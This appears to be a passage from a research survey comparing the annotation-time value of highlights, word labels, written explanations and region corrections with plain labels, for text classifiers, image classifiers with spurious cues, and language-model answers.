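With 800 labelled reviews and no highlights, Zaidan and colleagues' classifier was 86.9% accurate. Labelling another 800 reviews raised accuracy by 1.6 points to 88.5%, while highlighting 400 of the original reviews raised it by 2.3 points to 89.2%. On average, highlighting a review therefore improved accuracy about 2.9 times as much as labelling a new one.

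An equal-time comparison also requires knowing how many reviews people could have labelled in the time they spent highlighting. Zaidan and colleagues timed four people on labelling, on highlighting and on both together, with 50 reviews for each. The table combines those times with the gains above.

| Annotator | Seconds to label a review | Highlighting time ÷ labelling time | Points gained per hour of labelling | Points gained per hour of highlighting |
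|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 62 | 1.6 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Student 2 | 28 | 4.8 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Researcher 1 | 37 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Researcher 2 | 104 | 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

An hour of highlighting raises accuracy nearly twice as much as an hour of labelling for three of the four students, but labelling raises it more for student 2.

The advantage disappears quickly, though. Highlighting the other 400 reviews raised accuracy only from 89.2% to 89.3%. At that rate, highlighting a review would have to take an eighth as long as labelling one to be worthwhile, and no annotator was close to that fast.

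### Starting without any labels

If a team has no labels yet, its annotators can label and highlight in one pass. This took 4% to 38% less time than doing the two jobs separately. Compared with labelling alone, it took 1.6 times as long for student 1, 1.9 and 2.4 times as long for the researchers, and 4.5 times as long for student 2.

The next table gives the cost of each training set, counting the time for one label as one unit.

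| Training set | Accuracy | Cost if highlighting doubles the time | Cost at student 2's factor of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 reviews, labels only | 86.9% | 800 | 800 |
| 800 reviews, half highlighted | 89.2% | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| 800 reviews, all highlighted | 89.3% | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 1,600 reviews, labels only | 88.5% | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 1,600 reviews, half highlighted | 91.7% | 2,400 | 4,400 |
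| 1,600 reviews, all highlighted | 92.2% | 3,200 | 7,200 |

If highlighting doubles the annotation time per review, labeling and highlighting 800 reviews takes as long as labeling 1,600. The model trained on the 800 highlighted reviews is 0.8 points more accurate, but this is close to a tie because it amounts to fewer than two reviews in the 200-review test set. Highlighting only half of the 800 is more efficient, with almost the same accuracy for three-quarters of the annotation time.

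At student 2's factor, highlighting 800 reviews takes as much annotation work as labeling 3,600. The collection had only 2,000 reviews, so nobody trained on that many labels. If every doubling of the labels added 1.6 points, as the step from 800 to 1,600 did, 3,600 labels would reach about 90.4%, a point above the highlighted reviews. This estimate is probably too high, because the learning curve was already flattening.

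The same flattening helps highlights at larger budgets. If a highlighted review costs twice as much as a label, 1,600 highlighted reviews cost as much as 3,200 labels. By the same extrapolation, those labels would reach about 90.1%, compared with 92.2% for the highlights. In Tao and Shokri's task with drawings of foxes and cats, by contrast, labels pulled ahead as the budget grew. The better choice depends on which kind of annotation can still improve the model more, and that differs between tasks.

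Student 2 spent about 12 seconds per highlight on the combined task, compared with student 1's 20, but marked twice as many highlights and labelled very quickly. A high factor can therefore mean that labelling is quick or that the annotator is marking too much. Zaidan and colleagues tested the effect of marking less by randomly deleting some highlights from every review. This worked about as well as keeping all the highlights on a matching share of the reviews. If student 2 had stopped after five highlights per review, the factor would have been about 2.7, and labelling and highlighting 800 reviews would have taken as long as labelling 2,200, which is roughly the break-even point by the extrapolation above.

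All of these calculations share a weakness, because the four people whose times were recorded didn't produce the training data. One of the researchers marked the highlights that trained the classifier, an average of 8.6 per review, and nobody recorded how long that took. Zaidan and colleagues also say they didn't establish that adding highlights helped significantly more than adding documents.

These figures are all for reviews from the same source as the training data. Highlights can help much more on new datasets. In Katakkar and colleagues' tests on such datasets, training on 300 of these reviews with highlights beat training on 1,200 with labels alone, so highlights were worth collecting at any factor up to four, which includes everyone except student 2. A team that cares only about same-source accuracy and a team that expects its data to change could reasonably make opposite choices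 with the same annotators.

Zaidan and colleagues consider film reviews almost the worst case for the extra time highlighting takes, because the annotator makes each label in a single quick judgment and then marks eight or nine phrases to justify it. They expect less overhead for tasks like marking relations between people and companies in a text, where each label takes longer and there is usually less evidence to mark. They also suggest asking for highlights only on rarer labels, where training data are scarcest.

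### Single words

Raghavan and colleagues timed six graduate students and two employees of an IT company, who averaged 2.8 seconds to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to label a document. The researchers treat 2.8 seconds as an upper limit because words may be easier to judge in a list.

Participants found 65% of the 20 most informative words for each topic, while a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents ranked only 38% of them in its own top 20. One participant with no background in finance often confused articles about company earnings with articles about acquisitions, so her document labels were poor. But she identified 14 of the 20 useful words for earnings, and her choices helped the classifier. For someone like her, time spent labelling documents may help the classifier less than the usual figures suggest.

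Raghavan and colleagues then measured how quickly a classifier learned when a program replayed the participants' answers. In each round, the program supplied the label for one document and feedback on up to ten words. The researchers report results by number of documents, which leaves out the time spent on words. Judging ten words takes 28 seconds, about twice as long as labeling a document, so a round with ten words takes about three times as long as one without any.

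The table accounts for that time using the average speeds. It gives F1 scores after 7 documents with and without words, and after 22 documents without words.

| Topic | 7 documents (1.7 minutes) | 7 documents and up to 50 words (up to 4.0 minutes) | 22 documents (5.2 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
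| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

With the same number of documents, feedback on words helps greatly on every topic. But on four of the five topics, the classifier did slightly better with 22 labelled documents, which take about a minute longer to label. Allowing for that extra minute, the two kinds of feedback are probably about even on these topics.

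The Hurricane Mitch topic is the exception. The classifier had to find reports about one storm among 67,000 news items, and it learned almost nothing from 22 labels. Anyone who knows the story can point to the word "Mitch" in three seconds. Pointing to words is likely to help most on topics like this one, where relevant documents are rare and a name or two identifies them.

The replay may understate the value of words because it counted any word that wasn't in the participants' original test as not relevant, though a live annotator might have recognized it. Words become less useful over time. For Hurricane Mitch, asking about them for more than ten rounds added little, so a team could stop there and spend the rest of its time on documents.

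### Six minutes with DUALIST

Settles ran a more direct test, in which people trained classifiers against the clock. Five members of his research group used DUALIST, his tool for labelling words and documents, on three collections: university web pages, newsgroup posts about science and film reviews. Each person spent six minutes on each collection with each of three versions of the tool:

- **Words and documents:** the program chose the documents it was least certain about and listed words for each label. Users could also type in words of their own.
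- **Chosen documents:** the program chose the documents in the same way but didn't ask about words.
- **Random documents:** the program picked documents at random.

The version with words learned faster in 13 of the 15 combinations of person and collection. It often came within 90% of the accuracy of a classifier trained on the whole labelled collection.

In the other two cases, it did about as well as the versions without words, and the users' behavior suggests why. One person labelled only four words for film reviews, typing them all in and ignoring the program's suggestions. Another found the words for course pages easier to label than the rest, so 71% of their word labels were for courses, and the classifier favored that label too much. Some of these labels were also doubtful, such as "instructor", which could equally suggest a page about a staff member.

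Labelling a word took an average of 3.2 seconds and labelling a document 10.8, so six minutes would be enough for about 110 words or 33 documents. People mostly labelled words for the first three minutes and documents for the last three, probably because they had run out of obvious words. They labelled documents faster when the tool also offered words, at 9.7 seconds each compared with 12.3 for random documents.

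This is good evidence because the users' feedback and the classifier's progress were timed together. However, the five users were Settles's colleagues and chose the order of the tasks, so practice could have affected the results. DUALIST also needs labelled words before it can learn from unlabelled documents, so only the version with labelled words could use them, and some of its gain may come from that extra text. A labels-only method that also learned from unlabelled documents would have been a stronger baseline.

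### Editing the model and writing explanations

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) compares EluciDebug, the email-sorting prototype that let people adjust word weights, with a conventional learning system. It reports that EluciDebug users understood the system 52% better and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. EluciDebug combined explanations with new ways of giving feedback, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the edits themselves.

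The largest figure comes from written explanations. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Varma and colleagues, 2018) describes BabbleLabble, a system that turns an annotator's sentence into a small labelling program. For example, an annotator looking for married couples in news stories might write that a pair is married because "her husband" appears between the two names. The program applies that rule to every unlabelled sentence, and a classifier trains on the resulting labels, including the incorrect ones.

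On three tasks of this kind, users reached similar F1 scores 5 to 100 times faster with explanations than with labels alone. A rule that labels thousands of sentences can easily save more time than it takes to write. But this requires a large supply of unlabelled text and reasons that a simple program can check. Such a program can check whether a sentence contains "her husband", but not whether its praise is sarcastic. The speedup also varied too widely for either end of the range to be a sound basis for a budget.

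*A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses rationales to create more training examples. A program keeps the label and the highlighted phrases but replaces some of the other words, so that the model learns to ignore them. People can then correct the model's rationales to produce further examples. Generating the examples takes almost no human time, so the human work is mainly marking and correcting rationales. Lu and colleagues report the largest benefits with few labelled examples. A team would still need to convert those gains into hours, as with Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews, before comparing them with the gains from more labels.

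### Thirty minutes against 24 hours

Joshi and colleagues make one of the strongest claims for rationales. They report that 30 minutes of highlighting improved a sentiment model's performance on new datasets about as much as 24 hours of labelling. If that 48-to-1 ratio held in general, labels would rarely be worth paying for.

They began with 1,000 labelled sentences from film reviews and considered three ways to spend more annotation time. Annotators could label new sentences, highlight some of the original 1,000, or label and highlight new sentences. To estimate how long each task would take, they had 178 crowd workers annotate 200 sentences, with three workers per sentence. The average times were 141 seconds for a label, 110 seconds for highlights when the label was known, and 263 seconds for both.

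The researchers worked out how many sentences could be annotated in each amount of time and took that many from the original dataset, which already had labels and highlights, so nobody annotated for 24 hours. They estimated that 30 minutes was enough to highlight 16 sentences and 24 hours was enough to label 615. The claim is therefore that highlighting 16 sentences out of 1,000 helped as much as labelling 615 new ones.

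The results for new datasets appear only as graphs, but a table gives exact figures for consistency on edited film reviews, which is the share of cases where the model got both versions right. The figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets. Without any extra annotation, consistency was 71.8% (6.8).

| Extra time | Labels | Highlights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68.2% (10.2) | 73.8% (2.4) | 65.0% (3.4) |
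| 30 minutes | 68.7% (9.2) | 72.2% (4.4) | 65.2% (16.9) |
| 5 hours | 71.6% (3.0) | 72.4% (4.6) | 74.5% (5.0) |
| 24 hours | 71.6% (8.8) | 73.4% (5.4) | 70.7% (11.9) |
| 48 hours | 77.1% (1.5) | 73.4% (5.4) | 78.7% (1.1) |

Here, 30 minutes of highlighting matches 24 hours of labelling only because neither made much difference. The highlights gained 0.3 points and the labels lost 0.3. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar pattern on the new datasets, where labelling generally took at least 24 hours to noticeably improve the model. When a day of labelling has little effect, almost any small early gain from highlighting will match it, so the ratio of the two times means very little.

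The results in the table are also noisy. Ten minutes of labelling produced four labels, and the score fell by 3.7 points. Adding four correct labels to 1,000 can't plausibly do that much damage. Chance is a simpler explanation than the one Joshi and colleagues suggest, which is that the new annotators may have labelled differently from the original ones. Their explanation doesn't fit an experiment that drew the extra sentences from the same dataset. Chance could equally account for the two-point gain from ten minutes of highlighting, which produced five highlighted sentences and a better score than any longer period of highlighting.

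Even the best results are uncertain. With 48 hours of labels, the score was 5.3 points above the starting model's, but the t-test that Joshi and colleagues use gives a p-value of about 0.15. The p-value for labels and highlights together is about 0.11.

### What the published version changes

Another oddity in the table is that the highlight scores for 24 and 48 hours are identical, including their standard deviations, and so are the scores on data from the training source. By the researchers' count, annotators could highlight 783 sentences in 24 hours and 1,556 in 48. Only 1,000 highlighted sentences were available, but that is still more than 783, so the two results should have differed.

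The conference version of Joshi and colleagues' paper repeats the times per sentence, but the caption of its graph gives rates about triple what those times imply.

| Task | Seconds per sentence | Sentences per hour at that speed | Sentences per hour in the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 141 | 26 | 77 |
| Highlights | 110 | 33 | 98 |
| Both | 263 | 14 | 42 |

Three workers annotated each sentence, so the times may be totals for all three. Workers earned 25 cents per label, which is about $6 an hour if each label took one worker 141 seconds, and $19 an hour if it took a third of that, 47 seconds. The researchers say they paid at least $16 an hour, which is consistent with the shorter time.

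If the experiment used the rates in the caption, annotators would have run out of sentences to highlight after about ten hours. The 24- and 48-hour models would then have trained on the same 1,000 highlighted sentences, which would explain the identical scores. Annotators would also have highlighted about 49 sentences in 30 minutes instead of 16, and produced about 1,850 labels in 24 hours instead of 615.

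This also affects the comparison at 48 hours, where labels lead highlights by 77.1% to 73.4%. The labels took the full 48 hours to collect, while the highlights probably took only ten. The lead therefore doesn't compare the two at equal annotation time, although a team with only 1,000 sentences to highlight would face the same limit.

The published version keeps the claim about 30 minutes and 24 hours but leaves out the results by annotation time on edited reviews. It also reports that, with more annotation time, labelling and highlighting new sentences beats labelling alone, even though annotators finish only about half as many sentences in the same time. In the table for edited reviews, labelling and highlighting also scores higher at 48 hours, but the difference of 1.6 points is well within the noise.

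On data from the training source, labels did better than highlights except when annotation time was short. Accuracy started at 91.0%. After 30 minutes of annotation, it was 91.2% with highlights and 90.9% with labels. After 24 hours, it was 91.2% with highlights and 92.4% with labels.

The annotation times are also unusual. Labelling one sentence took 47 seconds even on the faster reading, while Settles's users labelled whole documents in 11 seconds and student 2 labelled full-length film reviews in 28. Slow labelling makes highlighting look quick by comparison. In this experiment, highlighting a sentence took 0.8 times as long as labelling one, whereas for Zaidan and colleagues' annotators the figure was between 1.5 and 4.8. A small study with nine computer science students showed similar trends, so the result may hold for short sentences, which have little to highlight. The ratio is not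 a safe guide for a team with fast labellers.

The experiment is still consistent with the more modest claim that a few dozen highlights may help a model on new data when labelling for the same amount of time would produce too few labels to matter. But it does not give a reliable estimate of how many hours of labelling the highlights replace.

### Real and simulated annotators

When researchers time one group of people but train the model on someone else's annotations, they assume that the timed group's feedback would have been equally useful. Lee and colleagues' simulation of corrections in XMD relied on the same assumption. The table separates such studies from those in which the annotators' own feedback trained the model.

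| Study | Whose time the comparison uses | What trained the model | Result for similar amounts of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotators' own feedback** | | | |
| Settles | Five colleagues | Their word and document labels, given live | Words and documents beat documents alone in 13 of 15 cases |
| Kulesza and colleagues | Users of EluciDebug and of a conventional system | Their corrections, given live | EluciDebug users up to twice as efficient |
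| Hancock and colleagues | People writing explanations or labels | Rules made from their explanations | Explanations 5 to 100 times faster |
| **Replayed or substituted feedback** | | | |
| Raghavan and colleagues | Eight participants | The participants' recorded word choices, replayed by a program | About even on four topics; words far ahead on a rare one |
| Zaidan and colleagues | Two students and two researchers | Another researcher's highlights | Highlights ahead for three annotators, labels for one |
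| Lee and colleagues | Two students | Existing highlights | Corrections most useful in the first hour |
| Joshi and colleagues | 178 crowd workers | Existing labels and highlights | Highlights possibly ahead on small budgets, labels on large ones |

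## Correcting what image classifiers look at

A person can strike out "Spielberg" with one click because a word is meaningful on its own. But the raw features of an image are pixels, and Ross and colleagues point out that single pixels mean little to people, which makes machine rationales hard to read and corrections hard to specify. People draw regions instead, which takes longer than clicking a word.

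The drawn outline doesn't always have to be exact. *Grad-CAM*, a common heatmap method, weights the features from a late layer of an image network by how strongly they raise the score for a label, then adds them up. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, that layer often has a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide, so an outline accurate to the pixel is much finer than the heatmap it corrects.

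Painting over a region can also create a new cue. If only the horse photographs in a collection have watermarks and a program paints each watermark gray, the gray patch predicts "horse". CAIPI, which turns corrections into altered copies of training images, can reduce this risk by varying the replacement. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) describes a version that keeps the person in a photograph unchanged and alters the background in several ways, such as inverting its colors or reducing the number of shades. Penalties on gradients or heatmaps avoid the problem because they don't require altered images.

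### A gray square in the corner

Ross and colleagues built a test that many later studies copied. They added a 4×4 gray square to a random corner of every image in a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25 × the digit, so every 3 had a square of shade 180. In the test images, the shade was random.

On the ordinary digits, the network classified 98% of training images and 96% of test images correctly. With the squares added, its accuracy was 99.6% on training images but only 55% on test images, and it misread one 7 as a 3 because of the square. A program then marked the square in each training image as irrelevant. Training with the gradient penalty returned test accuracy to its level on ordinary digits.

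Far fewer corrections can be enough. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) put squares in all four corners of the images and corrected 189 images, about 0.4% of the training data. Accuracy was then within 1.7 points of the original.

The version of the gradient penalty that needs no marks also recovered the baseline accuracy, although some models in later rounds went back to using the squares.

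These results show that the update methods work when the correction is perfect. But the cue is small, separate from the digit, and in a position given to the program in advance. None of these conditions is likely to hold for a fault found in real data.

### Leaves on agar

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, found a fault of that kind. They had 2,410 images of healthy and diseased sugar beet leaf discs on agar, a nutrient jelly. The images were hyperspectral, meaning they recorded many more wavelengths than red, green and blue. A network reached 99% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on healthy and on infected leaves.

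The researchers thought the network's results were suspiciously good. Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that the network identified infected leaves by the agar, even when the leaves had visible spots. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently.

A plant biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a classification. The researchers therefore created a mask for every image and penalized the network for using anything outside the leaf. They had no test images without the agar cue, so they made some by replacing the background with a uniform color.

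| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background set to the average background color | 81% | 87% |
| Background set to the average color of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network lost four points on the original images, where the agar is a useful clue. The uncorrected network did no better than guessing on the edited images. Some of its drop may have come from how unusual those images look rather than from losing the clue, so images of leaves on a different surface would be a better test.

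The same correction failed on ordinary color images. The researchers tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1,000, but none produced acceptable heatmaps in every run. They explain the failure by noting that the corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside the visible range, which color images don't record.

Schramowski and colleagues also corrected a classifier that recognized horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. After the correction, the heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag, but accuracy over five categories fell from 78% to 73%.

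### Boxes instead of outlines

Drawing a rectangle around an object takes much less work than tracing its outline, but the rectangle also contains some background. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tested whether this matters on two large collections of everyday photographs. They measured the share of the evidence that falls inside the box:

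share inside = positive importance inside the box ÷ positive importance in the whole image

If a heatmap's positive scores add up to 10 and 6 of that lies inside the box, the share is 0.6. Rao and colleagues' Energy loss trains the model to maximize this share. The L1 loss instead compares the heatmap with the box pixel by pixel, which pushes every pixel inside the box towards full importance, including the background in the corners. The Energy loss doesn't specify which pixels inside the box should matter, so it works even with loosely drawn boxes. When the researchers enlarged the boxes by up to 50%, results with the Energy loss hardly changed, while those with the L1 loss got markedly worse.

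On one collection, boxes for 1% of the training images (25 photographs) raised the share of the model's attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 points and lowered F1 by only 0.3 points. Even at a minute per photograph, drawing them would take less than half an hour. Boxes for 10% of the images did about as well as boxes for all of them.

A higher share inside the box usually came with slightly lower accuracy on these collections, because an object's surroundings also help identify it in the test photographs. Rao and colleagues therefore used a third collection in which the surroundings are an unreliable clue. In its training images, all the landbirds appear on land and all the waterbirds on water, while the test images show both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. The researchers used boxes for a random 1% of the training images and averaged the results of four runs.

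| Training | Waterbirds on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| L1 loss | 51.1% | 69.5% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% |

The gain of almost 13 points on waterbirds on land is large for so little annotation, but the model still misclassified 44% of these images. The boxes reduced its reliance on the background but did not eliminate it.

### Marking the wrong region or the right one

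An annotator can mark what the model should ignore or what it should use. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022) compared these two kinds of feedback on small clothing images with added squares in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*. They scored heatmaps from 0 to 1 by how much they overlapped with the clothing.

| Feedback | Overlap with the clothing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
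| None | 0.27 | 87.7% |
| Mark the clothing | 0.44 | 85.2% |
| Mark the square | 0.65 | 85.5% |

They conclude that marking the wrong region is more valuable. It produced better heatmaps, but both kinds of feedback lowered accuracy. The squares also seem to have had little effect on the network to begin with. Without feedback, the heatmaps barely overlapped with them (0.05), and accuracy was far above the 48% that Teso and Kersting reported for an uncorrected network on similar images. The experiment is therefore a poor test of which kind of feedback corrects a fault.

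*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on models that had a fault. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs. The images of digits and clothing have added squares, and some of the skin photographs contain colored patches next to the lesion.

| Method | What it does with the marked region | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
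|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| RRR (the gradient penalty) | Penalizes gradients in the wrong region | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| RRR-G | Penalizes Grad-CAM scores there | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| RBR | Penalizes it through influence functions, which trace the effect of training examples | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | Penalizes its contribution as traced through the network | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
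| HINT | Rewards use of the right region | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| CAIPI | Adds copies with the wrong region changed | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

Without the squares, accuracy was 98.8% on digits and 89.1% on clothing, so several methods recovered all the lost accuracy. HINT, the only method that rewards a model for using the right evidence, did not improve accuracy on clothing. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which a model can earn by using the shirt while still using the square. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why HINT gained 21 points on the same images when the masks were incomplete.

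Arbitrary masks served as a control. On digits, the gradient penalty gained 19.9 points with correct masks and 3.3 with arbitrary ones, so the location of the marks mattered. CDEP gained 18.2 points with correct masks and 17.8 with arbitrary ones, which suggests that its improvement had little to do with the feedback. RBR lost 22 points with arbitrary masks, which suggests it could do badly when annotators make mistakes. For most methods on digits, masks that covered only part of the square worked nearly as well as complete ones, but CAIPI's gain fell from 20 points to 6.7 because its altered copies still contained some of the square. CAIPI also needed many more corrections than the gradient penalty, which needed only a few dozen.

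No method improved accuracy on skin lesions, although the corrections changed the heatmaps. With RRR-G, the Grad-CAM score for the colored patches fell from 35.2 to 0.9, and the LIME score, which the training didn't target, fell from 63.6 to 34.7. Accuracy may not have improved because the models relied on another bad cue. After the gradient penalty, heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, which the researchers hadn't known about. Correcting a classifier on real images will probably require checking the heatmaps a second time.

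### Faults that have no location

A heatmap can show that a model looks at a cell, but not whether it responds to the cell's structure or its size. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, the structures that contain egg cells. Growing follicles have extra layers of cells, but they also tend to be bigger. Based on the dataset's counts, a rule using size alone would be right 82% of the time. Marking the follicle as relevant wouldn't help, because its size is visible in the same place as its layers.

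Their method, CFKD, asks for a judgment instead of a drawing:

1. A generator edits an image just enough to change the model's output.
2. A teacher compares the two images and decides whether the correct label has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, for example because only the follicle's size changed, the program adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.
4. The model retrains, and the process repeats.

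Bender and colleagues scored models by averaging accuracy over four groups, such as small growing follicles and large growing follicles. A model that used only size would score 50%. CFKD raised the score from 65.9% to 83.9%, while the best of the other methods reached 79.8%. In a separate test on synthetic squares, a model's accuracy fell to chance when the teacher answered at random, so the teacher's judgments mattered.

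The other methods received perfect labels for which images contained the cue, which Bender and colleagues say put CFKD at a disadvantage. But CFKD had privileged information too in most of their experiments, because its teacher was another network trained on data without the artificial link between cue and label. The method also depends on a good image generator. On slides of possible cancer tissue, CFKD raised the score from 55.3% to 78.7% with the researchers' preferred generator but brought no improvement with three older ones.

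The gains were smaller for a *foundation model* (a large network already trained on many images of tissue), which started with a higher score. Its score rose from 70.6% to 75.2% with only its final layer retrained on the slides.

### One correction for many images

The biologist's decision about agar covered every leaf because a program could find the background. For a cue that moves around or has no clear edge, a correction can refer to a *concept*, such as the tint that one hospital's scanner leaves on its slides. A program collects a network's internal features for slides with and without the tint, then finds the direction that separates the two groups. The RR-ClArC method penalizes the network if its output changes along that direction:

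concept penalty = (gradient · concept direction)²

RR-ClArC applies the gradient penalty to a concept instead of a pixel. In Bender and colleagues' comparison, it raised the score on the cancer slides from 55.3% to 81.3%, slightly more than CFKD did. A single instruction to ignore the scanner affects every slide, but someone first has to recognize the cue and supply examples with and without it.

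Users can also state such corrections in words. Friedrich and colleagues give the example "Never base the decision on the shape of object X", and *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) develops this kind of feedback for models whose explanations refer to objects and their properties. After a model's first round of training, *Clarify* (2024) collects written descriptions of spurious cues from people with no machine-learning expertise.

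Users can also correct a model on many images at once by rejecting a *prototype*, a stored example that the model compares with new images, as in "this looks like that beak". If a prototype shows a watermark, a user can reject it once, and the model stops using that comparison on every image. As with removing a word from a whole text dataset, this risks discarding useful evidence, because a prototype that shows both a beak and some water may be partly valid.

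### What real annotators did

Most of the corrections in these experiments came from programs or existing annotations. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can supply such corrections, using 713 crowd workers. Each saw blurred photographs of faces with a box that supposedly showed what a classifier had used. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face, but couldn't resize it.

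In the first of two experiments, people's boxes covered 76% of the correct area on average, with 88% on easy images and 62% on hard ones. They covered 80% when the model's box was right and 69% when it was wrong. Anchoring may not explain this gap, because anyone who simply confirms a correct box gets a perfect score.

The order of the model's mistakes made little difference. The classifier was fictitious and no model was trained on the boxes, but Rao and colleagues' results with enlarged boxes suggest that errors of this size might be tolerable with the right loss function.

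The task also told people what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) trained models on X-rays with a tag, a stripe or a blur as the spurious cue and ran a study with 200 participants. It suggests that explanations may not reveal a cue that nobody expects. A blur is especially hard to detect because it covers the whole image.

| Study | Feedback | Who supplied it | Compared with extra labels? |
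|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Exact masks | A program | Only on toy images |
| Schramowski and colleagues | One rule, turned into masks | A biologist | No |
| Rao and colleagues | Boxes | Existing annotations | No |
| Hagos and colleagues | Right or wrong regions | A program | No |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Right or wrong regions | A program | No |
| Bender and colleagues | Accept or reject an edited image | Mostly a network, with a person on one synthetic dataset | No |
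| Pesenti and colleagues | Confirm or move a box | 713 crowd workers | No model trained |

The toy-image comparison counts examples but not the time needed to draw the masks. When Tao and Shokri included the cost of highlights, extra labels gave better results on larger budgets. But more labels wouldn't have helped with the leaves if every new infected leaf had also been on altered agar.

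## Feedback on the text and reasoning of language models

Suppose a language model summarizes the Spielberg review as "The critic found the film slow but moving." The closest thing to a label here is a judgement of the whole summary, such as a score or a preference for another summary. A person could give finer feedback by highlighting "slow" and adding a reason ("the review never calls it slow"). If the model wrote out its reasoning first, the person could also point to the step that went wrong.

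Someone who strikes out "Spielberg" in a classifier's rationale is objecting to the evidence the model used, while someone who highlights "slow" in generated text is objecting to the output and usually can't know why the model wrote it. Feedback on the output is more dependable in one respect, because the person is judging the output itself and can't be misled by an unfaithful display of the model's reasoning. But it doesn't identify what caused the problem, so the cause has to be found during training.

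### Highlights on a model's answers

CH-Wang and colleagues compared highlights of this kind with ordinary verdicts in December 2025. Their procedure had four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 read a document, such as a restaurant review or a news story, and wrote demanding questions about it. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each question.
2. An annotator highlighted passages they liked or disliked in both answers and ticked reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy". They also chose the better answer.
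3. Llama received the answer, the highlights, the reasons and the source document. It then fixed one disliked passage at a time, working from the start of the answer to the end.
4. The researchers paired each version with the next, marked the later one as better, and trained Llama on the pairs.

One question was about what a customer expected of a restaurant called Nacho Daddy. The original answer was that the customer expected generous toppings. The rewritten answer added that a poor ratio of toppings to chips can make the dish feel incomplete.

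The four annotators marked 1,303 disliked passages in 277 answers, but only 145 liked ones. People compared the trained models' answers to 40 new prompts, and a language model judged answers to 138. The table gives Elo scores, which turn head-to-head results into a ranking. With a gap of 169 points, as between 1634 and 1465, the higher-rated model should win about 73% of the time.

| What Llama trained on | Elo, human judges | 95% interval for the gap to the top model | Elo, machine judge |
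|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Finished rewrites, as text to imitate | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| The better and worse of two answers | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| Original answer and first edit | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original answer and finished rewrite | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Each version and the next, 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
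| Each version and the next, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | – | 1629 |

The stepwise pairs worked better than ordinary verdicts, although the interval for the difference barely excludes zero with human judges. The difference was larger with the machine judge. CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their protocol produces training pairs more than nine times as fast as plain comparison does, but they warn against simply counting pairs. Their results support the warning, since 277 stepwise pairs did about as well as 1,303.

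In the same passage, they write that 9% more annotation time raised the Elo score from 1612 to 1634. But 1612 is the score for training on finished rewrites, which required the same highlights. The relevant starting point is 1465, so the extra time raised the score by more than they say.

### How much did the rewriting contribute?

None of the runs used rewrites made without human highlights. Llama might have improved its answers if simply asked to revise them, in which case some or all of the gain would have required no annotation time. CH-Wang and colleagues say they haven't yet tried using feedback from a language model.

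When Shrestha and colleagues trained models on random image regions, accuracy rose as much as it did with regions that people had chosen. The equivalent control here would be to give Llama the same number of highlights in random places. A further run could ask it to revise the answer with no highlights. Fixing every disliked passage worked better than fixing only the first, but it also meant more rewriting, so this result doesn't settle whether the choice of passages matters.

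On 100 items that all four annotators annotated, they agreed moderately on which answer was better (kappa 0.47), but their agreement on exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that an annotator who leaves a passage unmarked may still accept someone else's objection to it. That is plausible, because nobody told the annotators how many passages to mark, and the film-review annotators in the study by Zaidan and colleagues also differed mainly in when they stopped marking. But it remains a guess until someone asks annotators whether they agree with each other's highlights. If they mostly disagreed, the model would be learning one person's taste from each answer.

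### What a reason costs

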